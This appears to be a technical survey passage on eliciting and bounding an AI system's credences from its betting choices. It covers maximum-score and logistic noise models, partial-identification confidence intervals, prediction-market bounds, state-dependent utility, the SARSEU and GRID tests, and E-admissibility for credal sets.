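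Some false assumptions can be detected only with certain kinds of menu. Suppose the system's credence in arrival is 0.7 and its utility is the square root of the payoff. However many sure payments an observer offered against the ticket, treating payoffs as utilities would always leave some credence close to 0.49 that fits the choices. Adding a ticket on non-arrival reveals the error. The system takes a sure 0.5 over the ticket on arrival, since 0.5 has a utility of about 0.71, and a sure 0.1 over the ticket on non-arrival, since 0.1 has a utility of about 0.32. If payoffs were utilities, these choices would require a credence in arrival that is both at most 0.5 and at least 0.9.

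An empty set doesn't show which assumption is false. The payoffs may not be the utilities, the system may have made a mistake, or its credence may have changed from one prompt to the next. Andrews suggests assigning the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because probabilities given by "a weather forecaster" and by another character need not agree. Contradictions also turn up in data about people. Komarova found that no parameter values satisfied all the inequalities from a data set on married women's decisions to work, and offered several ways to find values that come close to satisfying them.

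### Noise with a median of zero

An observer who repeats menus needs some assumption about noise. In the 1970s, Manski proposed the maximum score method, which assumes much less than the logistic model does. Suppose the system takes the ticket over a sure payment *c* whenever

*p* − *c* + noise ≥ 0

with fresh noise in each run. The method requires only that the noise have a median of zero on every menu, so that it is as likely to favour the ticket as the sure payment. The system then takes the ticket in at least half of all runs if its credence is at least *c*, and in fewer than half otherwise. Horowitz and Lee (2026), in *Binary classification with the maximum score model and linear programming*, state the model for any fixed quantile, not only the median. They leave the noise otherwise unrestricted, so it can have any shape and can differ from menu to menu in an unknown way.

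Under this assumption, the earlier shares of 73 and 27 per cent again imply a credence between 0.4 and 0.6. Shares of 51 and 49 per cent, or 99 and 1 per cent, would give the same bounds.

The method is named for how it scores each candidate credence, which is by counting the choices that credence predicts correctly. Suppose the AI chooses the ticket in 73 of 100 runs of the first menu and the sure payment in 73 of 100 runs of the second. Any credence between 0.4 and 0.6 predicts the ticket on the first menu and the sure payment on the second, so it predicts 73 + 73 = 146 of the 200 choices correctly. A credence below 0.4 predicts the sure payment on both menus and scores 27 + 73 = 100. A credence above 0.6 predicts the ticket on both and also scores 100. All credences between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore tie for the highest score.

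Repeating these two menus only makes the observer more certain, for each menu, whether the system takes the ticket more than half the time. If it does so 73 per cent of the time, the majority choice in 25 runs will differ from its more frequent choice in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. After that, further runs add almost nothing, while a new sure payment of 0.5 could halve the interval. But tightening the bounds means adding payments closer to the credence, and these need more runs to control sampling error. In the earlier logistic example with a credence of 0.5, the system would take the ticket over a sure 0.49 in only 52.5 per cent of runs, and the observer would need more than 2,000 runs to identify the more frequent choice as reliably.

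When a sure payment exactly equals the credence, collecting more data may not settle which interval the maximum score method reports. Suppose a system splits its choices evenly when offered a sure 0.5. If small amounts of noise are always possible, its credence must be exactly 0.5. But in any finite number of runs, one option will usually be slightly ahead by luck, and the method will report either the interval from 0.4 to 0.5 or the one from 0.5 to 0.6. Khan, Komarova and Nekipelov (2026), in *Random Set Quantile Estimation of Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, show that, with discrete data, maximum score and other classical estimators can converge to a random set in this way, and that even with unlimited data the highest-scoring values can form an outer region.

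Choosing the weaker assumption means accepting wider bounds. Dickstein and Morales (2013), in *Accounting for Expectational and Structural Error in Binary Choice Problems*, studied firms' decisions to export and concluded that dropping the assumed form of the noise "greatly reduces" what the data can show, but they kept the assumption for their main analysis. They also found in simulations that some earlier methods, which left out one source of noise, produced sets that were too small and could miss the true value. Relying on an assumed curve is also risky. In Komarova's simulations, the noise had a median of zero but wasn't independent of the other variables, and the logistic estimate fell inside the identified set but far from the true value.

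A sensible compromise is to report both the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and the logistic estimate of 0.5, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the assumed curve. Both results can be wrong if the system has a general bias towards tickets, because the noise then has a median above zero. In the earlier example, a system with this bias and a credence of 0.4 would take the ticket over a sure 0.45 in 62 per cent of runs, so the maximum score method would wrongly put its credence at 0.45 or more. Offering tickets on non-arrival would again reveal the error.

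### Averages and confidence intervals

Perhaps the choices vary because the credence itself does. A model that writes out its reasoning may reach a different view of the shipment in each run and then act on it without error. On that reading, 27 per cent of runs have a credence of at most 0.4, 46 per cent have one between 0.4 and 0.6, and 27 per cent have one of at least 0.6. The average credence is lowest if every run is at the bottom of its range:

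0.27 × 0 + 0.46 × 0.4 + 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.346

and the same calculation with the top of each range gives 0.654. So the choice shares that implied a single credence between 0.4 and 0.6 under median-zero noise now imply an average between about 0.35 and 0.65. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) takes a similar approach to preferences, treating a finite number of observed choice probabilities as linear constraints on an otherwise unrestricted distribution.

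The same method applies to an average over many cases, but the bounds are then estimates. Suppose the observer draws 400 shipments at random and, for each one, offers the system a choice between a ticket on its arrival and a sure 0.5. The system takes 60 per cent of the tickets. Its average credence for these shipments is at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and at most 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a different sample, the share might have been 58 or 62 per cent, which would shift both bounds.

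Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, distinguish two kinds of confidence interval. One covers the entire identified set with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The other covers the true value with that probability, and it can be shorter. If the identified set is wide, the true value can be close to only one of its ends, so only an error at that end can exclude it. In the example, each bound has a standard error of about 0.012. To cover the whole identified set, the observer extends it by 1.96 standard errors at each end, which gives an interval from 0.276 to 0.824. To cover the true average, 1.645 standard errors are enough, and the interval runs from 0.280 to 0.820.

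This shortcut fails when the identified set is narrow compared with the sampling error, because the true value can then be close to both ends. The real coverage can drop from 95 to about 90 per cent. Imbens and Manski correct for this by using a multiplier *C* that solves

Φ(*C* + width / standard error) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The multiplier is 1.645 for a wide set and rises to 1.96 as the width shrinks to zero. When the observer also has to estimate the width, matters are more delicate. Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, pointed out that their general result tacitly assumes an unusually precise estimate of it, and proposed an alternative interval. In the shipment example the width is always exactly 0.5, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

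Sampling error matters much less here than the identification problem. With 1,600 shipments instead of 400, the observer could cut the margin at each end from 0.020 to 0.010, but the system's average credence could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8. A second question about each of the original 400 shipments, with a sure payment of 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the first answer, would cut the width of the identified set from 0.5 to 0.25.

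### What a market price reveals

The best-known dispute about bounds of this kind concerns prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) found that, even under simple assumptions, the price of such a contract gives only bounds on the traders' average probability for the event, though commentators often read the price as the average itself.

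He assumes that traders maximise expected winnings, take the price as fixed, and have budgets unrelated to their beliefs. At a price of π, anyone whose credence is above π spends their whole budget on the contract, and each dollar buys 1/π contracts. The market supplies one contract for each dollar of traders' budgets. Demand equals supply when the share of traders with a credence above π, divided by π, is 1, so

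share of traders with a credence above π = π

At a price of 0.7, for instance, 70 per cent of traders have a credence above 0.7. The average is lowest if those traders are only just above 0.7 and the rest are at 0, and highest if they are at 1 and the rest are just below 0.7. In general, the average belief lies between

π² and 2π − π²

which is 0.49 to 0.91 at a price of 0.7. The bounds are widest at a price of 0.5, where they run from 0.25 to 0.75, and narrow towards the extremes. The price is always the midpoint, but nothing in the model makes the midpoint more likely than other values. The bounds also survive if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards the price after seeing it.

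Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that the price is usually close to the average belief. Manski's traders stake everything on the slightest difference between their credence and the price, which few real people would do. Wolfers and Zitzewitz suppose instead that traders have logarithmic utility. A trader with wealth *y* and credence *q* then buys

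*y*(*q* − π) / [π(1 − π)]

contracts. With 100 dollars, a credence of 0.6 and a price of 0.5, that is 40 contracts, whereas one of Manski's traders would buy 200. Because the number of contracts rises in proportion to *q* − π, purchases and sales balance exactly when the price equals the average credence. For other common utility functions, when beliefs were spread over 10 percentage points, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the price was typically within one percentage point of the average, except in Manski's case. They called his assumptions the worst case.

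They also looked at the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, when a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 0.55 dollars and polls suggested that 62 per cent of people thought he was more likely to win. For a range of utility functions and three shapes of the distribution of beliefs, they calculated an average belief between 0.54 and 0.59. Manski's bounds at that price are 0.30 and 0.80.

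Most of the difference between Manski's bounds and Wolfers and Zitzewitz's estimates comes from the assumed shape of the belief distribution rather than from the utility functions. If traders bet as Manski supposes, and the polls describe their beliefs, then 55 per cent have a credence above 0.55, another 7 per cent are between 0.5 and 0.55, and 38 per cent are at or below 0.5. With no assumption about shape, the average credence could be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.78. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume a normal, beta or uniform distribution, and the same betting behaviour then gives an average between 0.57 and 0.59. Manski's widest bounds require beliefs that cluster at two points, such as 0 and just above the price. Such clusters are rare in practice, but his bounds are correct for someone who won't rule them out.

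Wolfers and Zitzewitz had direct evidence on the spread of beliefs from an American football contest in which players stated a probability for each game and a scoring rule rewarded honest answers. Across about 1.4 million predictions, market prices were close to the average stated belief and differed from it mainly by being further from 0.5. This supports their account of how prices behave in such markets, provided that contest players and traders have similar beliefs. However, the utility function that best explained the football prices implied much stronger risk aversion than the one that best explained stock option prices when compared with a consumer survey, so no single known utility function fits both groups in their data.

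## Bounds when the system's utility is unknown

The bounds of 0.4 and 0.6 on the system's credence in the shipment's arrival hold only if the payoffs are utilities, and nobody knows how an AI system values a payoff described in a prompt. A language model told of a prize of 100 units usually receives nothing, and it might treat 100 units as a hundred times as good as one unit, slightly better, or no better. A cautious observer therefore treats utility as a second unknown and reports which combinations of credence and utility fit the choices.

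Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates the difficulty with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers another a share of some money. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists took as evidence that people value fairness. Manski imagines six types of proposer, who differ in what they want and in how they think the chance of acceptance depends on the offer. If there are 10 dollars to divide, their best offers are:

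| Believed chance of acceptance | Wants only its own payoff | Wants a high product of both payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1/2 at an offer of 0 to 1 at an offer of 5 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| Rises from 0 at an offer of 0 to 1 at an offer of 5 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Rises from 0 at an offer of 0 to 1 at an offer of 10 | 5.00 | 6.67 |

Four of the six types offer half. An observer who sees that offer can rule out the other two types, but every belief in the table is still compatible with at least one utility function, and both utility functions with at least one belief. Bounds on the beliefs alone would therefore be as wide as before the offer, even though the joint set of beliefs and utility functions has shrunk.

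Economists usually get around this by assuming people know the true probabilities and then inferring their preferences. Manski finds the assumption implausible and shows that it can mislead. If young people ignore their own ability when predicting what schooling would earn them, a researcher who assumes they take it into account may wrongly conclude they don't care about earnings.

Bellemare, Bissonnette and Kröger (2010), in *Bounding Preference Parameters under Different Assumptions About Beliefs*, measured how much assumptions about beliefs narrow the bounds on preferences. In their experiment, 38 senders each chose between keeping 6 dollars and investing them with a partner, who received double the amount and could return any part of it. Twenty-four invested. The model gives each sender a value per dollar, a bonus for investing that reflects altruism or a concern for efficiency, and normally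 distributed noise. With the value per dollar fixed at 0.117, the researchers' own estimate, the bonus lies between −1.07 and 1.74 if senders may expect any return that the rules allow. If nobody expects to get back less after investing than after keeping the money, the upper limit falls to 1.04. If everyone knows the true average returns, only one value is possible. An observer of an AI system faces the reverse problem, in which assumptions about utility determine how narrow the bounds on belief are.

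### When the value of a payoff depends on the state

With no restriction on utility, the bounds on credence never narrow at all. Suppose that the value of a payoff may depend on the state of the world. A system might value money more if the shipment fails to arrive, for example, because it could spend the money on a replacement. As before, let *p*(*s*) be the system's credence in state *s* and *u*(*f*, *s*) the utility of option *f* in that state. Now take any other probability function *q* that gives every state a positive probability, and define a new utility function:

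*v*(*f*, *s*) = [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)] × *u*(*f*, *s*)

For an agent with credences *q* and utility *v*, the expected utility of *f* is

Σ *q*(*s*) × *v*(*f*, *s*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*, *s*)

because *q*(*s*) cancels in every state. This is exactly the expected utility that the original agent assigns to *f*. Since this is true of every option, the two agents make the same choices from every menu, including menus that nobody has offered yet. So every such *q* fits the data, and a million more choices would not exclude any of them.

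For instance, one system might have a credence of 0.5 in the shipment's arrival and value each unit at 1 whatever happens. Another might have a credence of 0.8 and value each unit at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 if the shipment arrives and at 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 if it doesn't. Both assign the ticket on arrival an expected utility of 0.5, and both value a sure payment of *c* units at *c*. Comparing the ticket with a lottery wheel doesn't distinguish the systems, since both are indifferent between it and a wheel ticket that wins on half the sectors. Giving them evidence doesn't distinguish them either, because when both learn that some states are impossible, they drop the same terms from their expected utilities and still make the same choices.

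The function *q* has to give every state positive probability because an agent that thinks a state impossible doesn't care what its options pay there, and the choices may show that the system does care. But a system that ignores payoffs in some state doesn't necessarily think the state impossible, because it may value nothing that it could receive there.

State-dependence causes trouble only when the state changes how much an extra unit is worth. If the system merely prefers that the shipment arrive, this adds the same amount to the expected utility of every option on the menu, so it can't affect the choice.

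The best-known way of avoiding the problem is due to Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, who in 1963 derived unique credences from preferences over options that yield a lottery with known odds in each state. They assumed that the agent ranks these lotteries the same way in every state. The system with a credence of 0.8 satisfies this assumption. It prefers more units to fewer and ranks every lottery over units identically in both states, although any difference in units matters four times as much to it when the shipment doesn't arrive. Savage's postulates also allow the scale of utility to differ between states. The credence is unique only if the observer also assumes that the scale is the same in every state, and no choice can test that assumption.

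The assumption is still sensible in many cases. If the event is rainfall in a distant town, it is hard to see why a unit of the prize should be worth four times as much when the town stays dry. An observer can make the assumption safer by choosing prizes unrelated to the event. For example, money is a poor prize for measuring a credence about a shipment if it could pay for a replacement, because it would then be worth more if the shipment were lost.

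A weaker assumption is that utility can depend on the action and the outcome, but not on the particular case. Suppose the observer studies many shipments, and the value of a unit may depend on whether a shipment arrives but not on which shipment it is. Any alternative explanation of the system's choices must then multiply every shipment's odds of arrival by the same factor. For example, credences of 0.5 and 0.75 that two shipments will arrive correspond to odds of 1 and 3. Multiplying both odds by 4 gives 4 and 12, or credences of 0.8 and about 0.92. With enough menus, the observer can learn that the second shipment's odds are three times the first's, but not what either credence is.

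### What one concave utility restores

Suppose a unit is worth the same in every state, but the observer doesn't know the shape of the utility function. A weak assumption is that the function is concave, meaning that each further unit adds no more utility than the one before. This allows any degree of risk aversion, including none, and rules out only risk-seeking.

If the utility of nothing is set at 0 and the utility of one unit at 1, a concave utility gives a sure 0.4 a utility of at least 0.4, so a system that takes the ticket over it must have a credence of at least 0.4. Choosing a sure 0.6 over the ticket is much less informative because it may only reflect caution, as 0.6 units could have a utility of anything from 0.6 to just under 1. The interval from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore widens to 0.4 to just under 1, which now includes the range from 0.63 to 0.77 implied by square-root utility.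 To get a better upper bound, the observer can offer a ticket on non-arrival. If the system takes it over a sure 0.3, its credence in non-arrival is at least 0.3, so its credence in arrival is at most 0.7.

This method gives wide bounds for a very cautious system, which will refuse most tickets. A better design lets the system divide a budget between arrival tickets and non-arrival tickets, in whatever amounts it likes. Suppose it buys *x* arrival tickets and *y* non-arrival tickets. If this is the best use of the budget, the last bit of money spent on each kind must add the same expected utility:

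*p* × *u*′(*x*) / (price of arrival ticket) = (1 − *p*) × *u*′(*y*) / (price of non-arrival ticket)

where *u*′ is marginal utility, the value of a little more. If *x* is larger than *y*, concavity implies that *u*′(*x*) is no larger than *u*′(*y*), and so

*p* / (1 − *p*) ≥ (price of arrival ticket) / (price of non-arrival ticket)

If a system buys more of one ticket than the other, the odds it assigns to that ticket's event are at least the ratio of that ticket's price to the other's. The system already stands to have more units if the event happens, so another unit in that case is worth no more to it than another unit if the event doesn't happen. Its credence in the event must therefore be high enough to justify the price.

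Suppose the tickets cost the same and the system buys more arrival than non-arrival tickets. Its odds of arrival are then at least 1 to 1, so its credence is at least 1/2. If the observer then doubles the price of arrival tickets and the system buys more non-arrival than arrival tickets, its odds of arrival are at most 2 to 1, so its credence is at most 2/3. These bounds hold whether the system is indifferent to risk or very cautious. The observer can narrow the interval further by trying price ratios between 1 and 2. This is similar to the method with same-prize tickets, but it doesn't require a wheel whose odds the system believes.

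The bounds stop narrowing if the system buys equal numbers of both tickets. When its marginal utility changes smoothly, equal purchases mean that the odds equal the price ratio. But a system with a sharp bend in its utility function, such as one that needs exactly 5 units and has little use for more, may buy equal numbers at many price ratios.

The bounds can fail when utility is not concave. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.9 in arrival and a budget of 10. Six units buy a spare part, fewer are almost worthless, and more are hardly better than 6. When both tickets cost 1, the system buys at least 6 arrival tickets. When arrival tickets cost 2, it can afford only 5, which is too few for the part, so it buys at least 6 non-arrival tickets for a one-in-ten chance of getting it. These purchases match the pattern that implied a credence between 1/2 and 2/3, even though the system's credence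 is 0.9. An observer who describes prizes to a language model should avoid any that are useful only above a threshold.

### Combining many purchases

So far the calculation has used only which ticket the system bought more of. The amounts contain further information. Suppose that when both tickets cost 1, the system buys 6 arrival tickets and 4 non-arrival tickets, and that when arrival tickets cost 2, it buys 3 and 7. Write *r* for the odds of arrival, *p*/(1 − *p*). The two purchases imply

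*r* × *u*′(6) = *u*′(4) and *r* × *u*′(3) = 2 × *u*′(7)

By concavity, *u*′(3) is at least *u*′(4) and *u*′(7) is at most *u*′(6), so *r* × *u*′(4) ≤ 2 × *u*′(6). Replacing *u*′(4) with *r* × *u*′(6) gives *r*² ≤ 2, so the odds are at most about 1.41. This lowers the upper bound on the credence from 2/3 to about 0.586 without any new purchase.

The economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito used comparisons like these to find a complete test of the theory for a finite number of purchases. They called it the Strong Axiom of Revealed Subjective Expected Utility (SARSEU), and Andrews proposes it as a check on language models. To apply it, make a list of pairs of amounts that the system bought, subject to three conditions:

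- In each pair, the amount on the left is larger than the amount on the right.
- Each state appears on the left as often as on the right.
- Each occasion appears on the left as often as on the right.

*New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) calls such a list doubly balanced. Each pair has a price ratio, which is the price of the left ticket divided by the price of the right ticket. SARSEU requires the product of these ratios to be at most 1 for every doubly balanced list.

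Each price equals the credence in the state times the marginal utility of the amount bought, times a factor that depends on the occasion. When the observer multiplies the ratios, the occasion factors cancel because the occasions balance, and the credences cancel because the states balance. Only ratios of marginal utilities remain, and under concavity none of these can exceed 1. The credence stayed in the calculation that gave *r*² ≤ 2 because that calculation balanced the occasions but not the states.

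Suppose a system buys 5 arrival tickets and 2 non-arrival tickets when arrival tickets cost twice as much, but 8 arrival tickets and 9 non-arrival tickets when prices are equal. Pairing 5 with 2 gives a price ratio of 2, and pairing 9 with 8 gives a ratio of 1. The product is 2, so the purchases violate SARSEU. If utility is the same in both states, no credence fits both purchases, because the first requires odds of arrival of at least 2 and the second requires odds of at most 1. But a system with a credence of 1/2 could make both purchases if its marginal utility fell faster when the shipment arrives than when it doesn't. So SARSEU can sometimes detect that the shape of utility depends on the state, but it can never detect that the scale does.

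Echenique and Saito proved that purchases satisfy SARSEU if and only if some positive credences and one increasing, concave utility function explain them all. They also showed that a linear program can test SARSEU, since there are too many lists to check one by one. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the logarithm of each price equals the logarithm of a credence plus the logarithm of a marginal utility minus a term for the occasion. Concavity also requires that larger amounts never have a higher marginal utility.

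To get bounds rather than only a pass or fail, an observer can find the lowest and highest logarithm of the odds that satisfy the same constraints. In the example with 6 and 4 tickets and then 3 and 7, this gives sharp bounds of 0 and half the logarithm of 2, which correspond to credences of 0.5 and about 0.586.

*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) allows for errors in how the agent perceives prices. If the relative error between two states is the same on every occasion, a change in the credences can cancel it out. A system that always perceived arrival tickets as 25% more expensive than they are would therefore pass the test, but the observer would report odds of arrival that are too low by a factor of 1.25.

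The generalized restriction of infinite domains (GRID) method, by Matthew Polisson, John Quah and Ludovic Renou, doesn't require concavity. The observer fixes a credence, which makes expected utility linear in the utilities of the payoffs, and then checks whether any increasing utility function could explain the purchases. A budget allows infinitely many combinations of tickets, but the observer needs to check only those made up of zero and amounts that the system bought on some occasion. These are enough because the observer can choose a utility function that is almost flat between these amounts, so that rounding any other affordable combination down to them loses almost nothing.

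In the example, the amounts are 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7. To test a credence of 0.9, the observer looks for increasing utilities for these amounts that meet two conditions. Buying 6 arrival and 4 non-arrival tickets must be at least as good as buying either 7 and 3 or 4 and 6, which cost the same. Buying 3 arrival and 7 non-arrival tickets must be better than buying either 4 and 4 or 6 and 0, which cost less. The utilities 0, 10, 10.01, 10.21 and 10.211 meet both conditions. Repeating the test for other credences shows that the purchases are consistent with any credence from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1. The upper bound of 0.586 in this example therefore comes entirely from assuming concavity.

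### A test on human investors

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) applied GRID to choices by 154 people. Each person divided a budget among three tickets 50 times, at randomly varying prices, and received the payoff from one of these decisions. Subjects knew that state 2 had a probability of 1/3, but for states 1 and 3 they knew only that the probabilities summed to 2/3.

Dembo and colleagues used the method to test models of choice, not to recover beliefs, although it could in principle bound each subject's credences. For each credence in state 1 from 0 to 2/3, they measured how well expected utility with that credence fitted each subject. On average, the fit at 1/3 was about the best, as the symmetry of the experiment would suggest. This doesn't establish that any particular subject had a credence of 1/3.

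Strict bounds would have been of little use for these data anyway, because only 20 of the 154 subjects made choices that fit any increasing utility function over combinations of tickets. For the other 134, no credence fits the choices, so the identified set is empty. Dembo and colleagues therefore scored each model by how far they had to shrink the budgets before it fitted. A score of 0.9 means that the model fits if each purchase only has to be at least as good as the combinations that cost up to 90 per cent of the budget. Expected utility with equal credences scored above 0.9 for 28.6 per cent of subjects. Its scores were statistically indistinguishable from those in a similar experiment, in which 168 subjects knew that all three states had a probability of 1/3.

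A broad family of models that let the agent use more than one probability function did considerably better, with 68.2 per cent of subjects above 0.9. A broader family is bound to fit at least as well, but the extra flexibility improved the fit more for real subjects than for simulated subjects who departed at random from equal credences.

Some purchases are inconsistent with any single credence, even if the observer knows only that the utility function is increasing. Dembo and colleagues give a version of Ellsberg's problem as an example. Suppose tickets on states 1, 2 and 3 cost 1, 2 and 3, and a subject buys 2, 3 and 1 of them. Buying 3 tickets on state 1 and 2 on state 2 would have been cheaper, so the subject must think state 1 less probable than state 2, which has a probability of 1/3. The prices for states 1 and 3 then swap, and the subject buys 1, 3 and 2 tickets. By the same reasoning,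 the subject's credence in state 3 must also be below 1/3, but the credences in states 1 and 3 have to add up to 2/3. An agent with a credal set could make both purchases by following the maxmin rule.

A good fit doesn't guarantee informative bounds. One subject bought nearly equal numbers of all three tickets at almost any prices, and expected utility with equal credences fitted these choices with a score of 0.965. An extremely cautious subject would buy this way whatever they believed, as long as no state seemed impossible to them. Another subject spent about the same amount on each ticket. Someone with logarithmic utility spends a share of their budget on each state equal to their credence in it, so an observer could infer credences of 1/3 from these choices, but only if they already knew that the utility was logarithmic.

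### When the decision rule is unknown too

Beliefs can also be confounded with the decision rule. Suppose a person in this experiment values a purchase at

1/2 × (utility of the smaller of the payoffs in states 1 and 3) + 1/3 × (utility of the payoff in state 2) + 1/6 × (utility of the larger)

Dembo and colleagues point out that at least two accounts fit this formula. The person may consider every probability for state 1 from 1/6 to 1/2 and judge each purchase by its worst case. Or the person may consider every probability from 0 to 2/3 and weight the worst case 3/4 and the best case 1/4. Every purchase has the same value under both accounts, so no choice between purchases could reveal which set of probabilities the person has.

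Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann consider the extreme case of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe an agent by a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour. If the planner can be anything, any behaviour is compatible with any goal. The agent might be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what it did, it might always do what its goals rank worst and want the exact opposite, or it might have no goals and simply behave that way. Similarly, Chambers and colleagues point out that a preference relation that is indifferent between all options explains any set of choices.

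Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer can't exclude such explanations just because they seem contrived. These explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour, while a realistic account of a person's goals and biases is likely to be more complicated. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour.

Their argument is about goals, but it also applies to credences. Suppose payoffs are utilities, and the system squares its credence before valuing a ticket. The two shipment choices then put *p* between 0.63 and 0.77, as they did with square-root utility. If the system might transform its credence by any increasing function that leaves 0 and 1 unchanged, every credence strictly between 0 and 1 fits the two choices. Comparisons with the lottery wheel would still give the correct bounds if the system transforms the wheel's chances the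 same way as its credences.

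## Agents with a set of probabilities: E-admissibility

When an observer treats a system as a precise agent, every choice gives information about the same probability function. If the system has a credal set instead, its choices may depend on different functions in the set, so the same data support weaker conclusions. How much weaker depends on the decision rule. E-admissibility is a natural rule to start with because it still requires every choice to maximise expected utility, but lets the probability function vary from one choice to the next. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the rule in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974).

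### Levi's case for indeterminate credences

Levi thought that evidence sometimes fails to justify an exact credence. In Ellsberg's urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, an agent has good grounds for a credence of 1/3 in red and 2/3 in "black or yellow", but no grounds for any particular split of the 2/3 between black and yellow. Levi held that declining to pick a number here could be "a very clear and cool judgment", and need not come from poor self-knowledge or a lack of computing power. He thought that even superhuman reasoners should sometimes have indeterminate credences, so his argument would apply to any AI system, however capable.

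In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) derives E-admissibility from his interpretation of a credal set. An agent includes a probability function in the set if it hasn't ruled out using that function to calculate expected utilities. The candidates for choice are therefore the options that are best under at least one of these functions. Levi compares this to belief, where nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling out the possibility that it is true.

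In his example, an agent can bet on a hypothesis, bet against it, or decline both bets. Each bet wins 55 dollars or loses 45, utility equals dollars, and the agent's credal set contains every probability from 0 to 1. If the hypothesis has probability *p*, the bet on it has expected utility 100*p* − 45 and the bet against it has expected utility 55 − 100*p*. Declining has utility 0, so it is better than the bet on the hypothesis only if *p* is below 0.45, and better than the bet against it only if *p* is above 0.55. No probability meets both conditions, so E-admissibility excludes declining when all three options are available. But if the agent can only accept or decline a single bet, it may decline, because some probabilities in its credal set give that bet negative expected utility.

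A precise agent can't decline both bets when it meets them on separate menus, since its credence would have to be at most 0.45 and at least 0.55, but Levi's agent can. The statistician Peter Walley worried about such refusals, because accepting both bets would earn 10 dollars whether or not the hypothesis is true. Levi replies that an agent that expects both offers should consider them together, and that one that doesn't expect the second offer has no reason to worry. When the bets are considered together, declining both is worth 10 dollars less than accepting both under every probability function, so E-admissibility excludes it. A language model that receives the two offers in separate context windows can't consider them together, so on Levi's view it could decline both without being irrational.

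### What a pick implies

Declining the bet on the hypothesis shows that the agent's credal set contains a probability of at most 0.45. Declining the bet against it shows that the set also contains a probability of at least 0.55. The set is therefore at least 0.1 wide, but the two picks put no upper limit on its width.

Each option on a menu has a set of probability functions, possibly empty, under which it is best. *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* credits Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli with a simple way of stating Levi's rule, which is that an option is E-admissible if and only if this set shares at least one function with the credal set. The observer therefore learns that the two sets overlap if the system picks the option, and that they don't if the system rejects it.

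Suppose the system's credal set for the shipment's arrival is an interval from *l* to *u*, and the menu has a ticket on arrival and a sure payment of *c*. The ticket is best under every probability of at least *c*, and the sure payment under every probability of at most *c*. The possible observations then have these implications:

| Observation | Implication for the credal set |
|---|---|
| The system picks the ticket | *u* ≥ *c* |
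| The system picks the sure payment | *l* ≤ *c* |
| The system rejects the sure payment | *l* > *c* |
| The system rejects the ticket | *u* < *c* |

For an imprecise agent, picking the ticket and rejecting the sure payment therefore constrain different ends of the interval.

Picks can't put an upper bound on the width of the credal set. If one credal set contains another, it permits every option the smaller set permits, because it includes all the same probability functions. So if a credal set fits a list of picks, every set that contains it also fits, including the set of all probability functions, which represents maximally indeterminate beliefs.

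This also makes it easy to test whether any credal set fits the picks, since the observer needs to check only the set of all probability functions. That set fits unless the system picked an option that is best under no probability function. Each pick can be checked separately with one linear program. No single probability function fits all four earlier choices about when the shipment would arrive, but each choice is best under some function, so all four are compatible with E-admissibility.

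One pick from a long menu can reveal more about an imprecise agent than several picks from short ones. If the agent picks *f* over *g* and, separately, *f* over *h*, it might use a different probability function from its set each time. If it picks *f* from a menu that also contains *g* and *h*, then *f* must be at least as good as both under a single function in the set. A precise agent has only one function, so the long menu and the separate picks give the same two inequalities.

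With two options on the menu, a pick is incompatible with E-admissibility only if the other option pays more in every state. Longer menus provide stricter tests. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane use a menu like the earlier one with two opposite tickets, but with a sure payment of 0.4 instead of 0.45. The sure payment is not best under any probability function, even though neither ticket pays more than 0.4 in both states. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the tickets would give an expected utility of 0.5 whatever happens to the shipment. According to a more general theorem by David Pearce, if an option is not best under any probability function, some random mixture of the available options has a higher expected utility in every state.

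This result requires the mixtures. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) remark in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* that if the credal set contains all probability functions, every option is E-admissible unless another option beats it in every state. The sure 0.4 is a counterexample unless the agent can also choose a random mixture of the tickets. An observer who wants to test E-admissibility with picks alone should put options like the sure 0.4 on some menus. If the system picks one, its choices violate E-admissibility for every credal set, although maximality may still permit them.

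Variation between runs also constrains the credal set. Suppose the system takes the ticket over the sure payment in 73 per cent of runs when the payment is 0.4 and in 27 per cent when it is 0.6. If the system has a precise credence and its noise has a median of zero, as assumed earlier, that credence is between 0.4 and 0.6. Now suppose instead that the system follows E-admissibility without making mistakes and has the same credal set in every run. Because it sometimes makes each choice at both payments, the set must contain a probability of at most 0.4 and one of at least 0.6. If the set is an interval, it therefore includes everything from 0.4 to 0.6 and may be wider.

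The exact shares add no information on this reading, because E-admissibility doesn't determine how often an agent picks each option it retains. Jansen and colleagues propose ways to measure how much of a credal set supports an option, such as the greatest distance between two probability functions in the set under which the option is best. But an agent can follow E-admissibility without picking the better-supported options more often.

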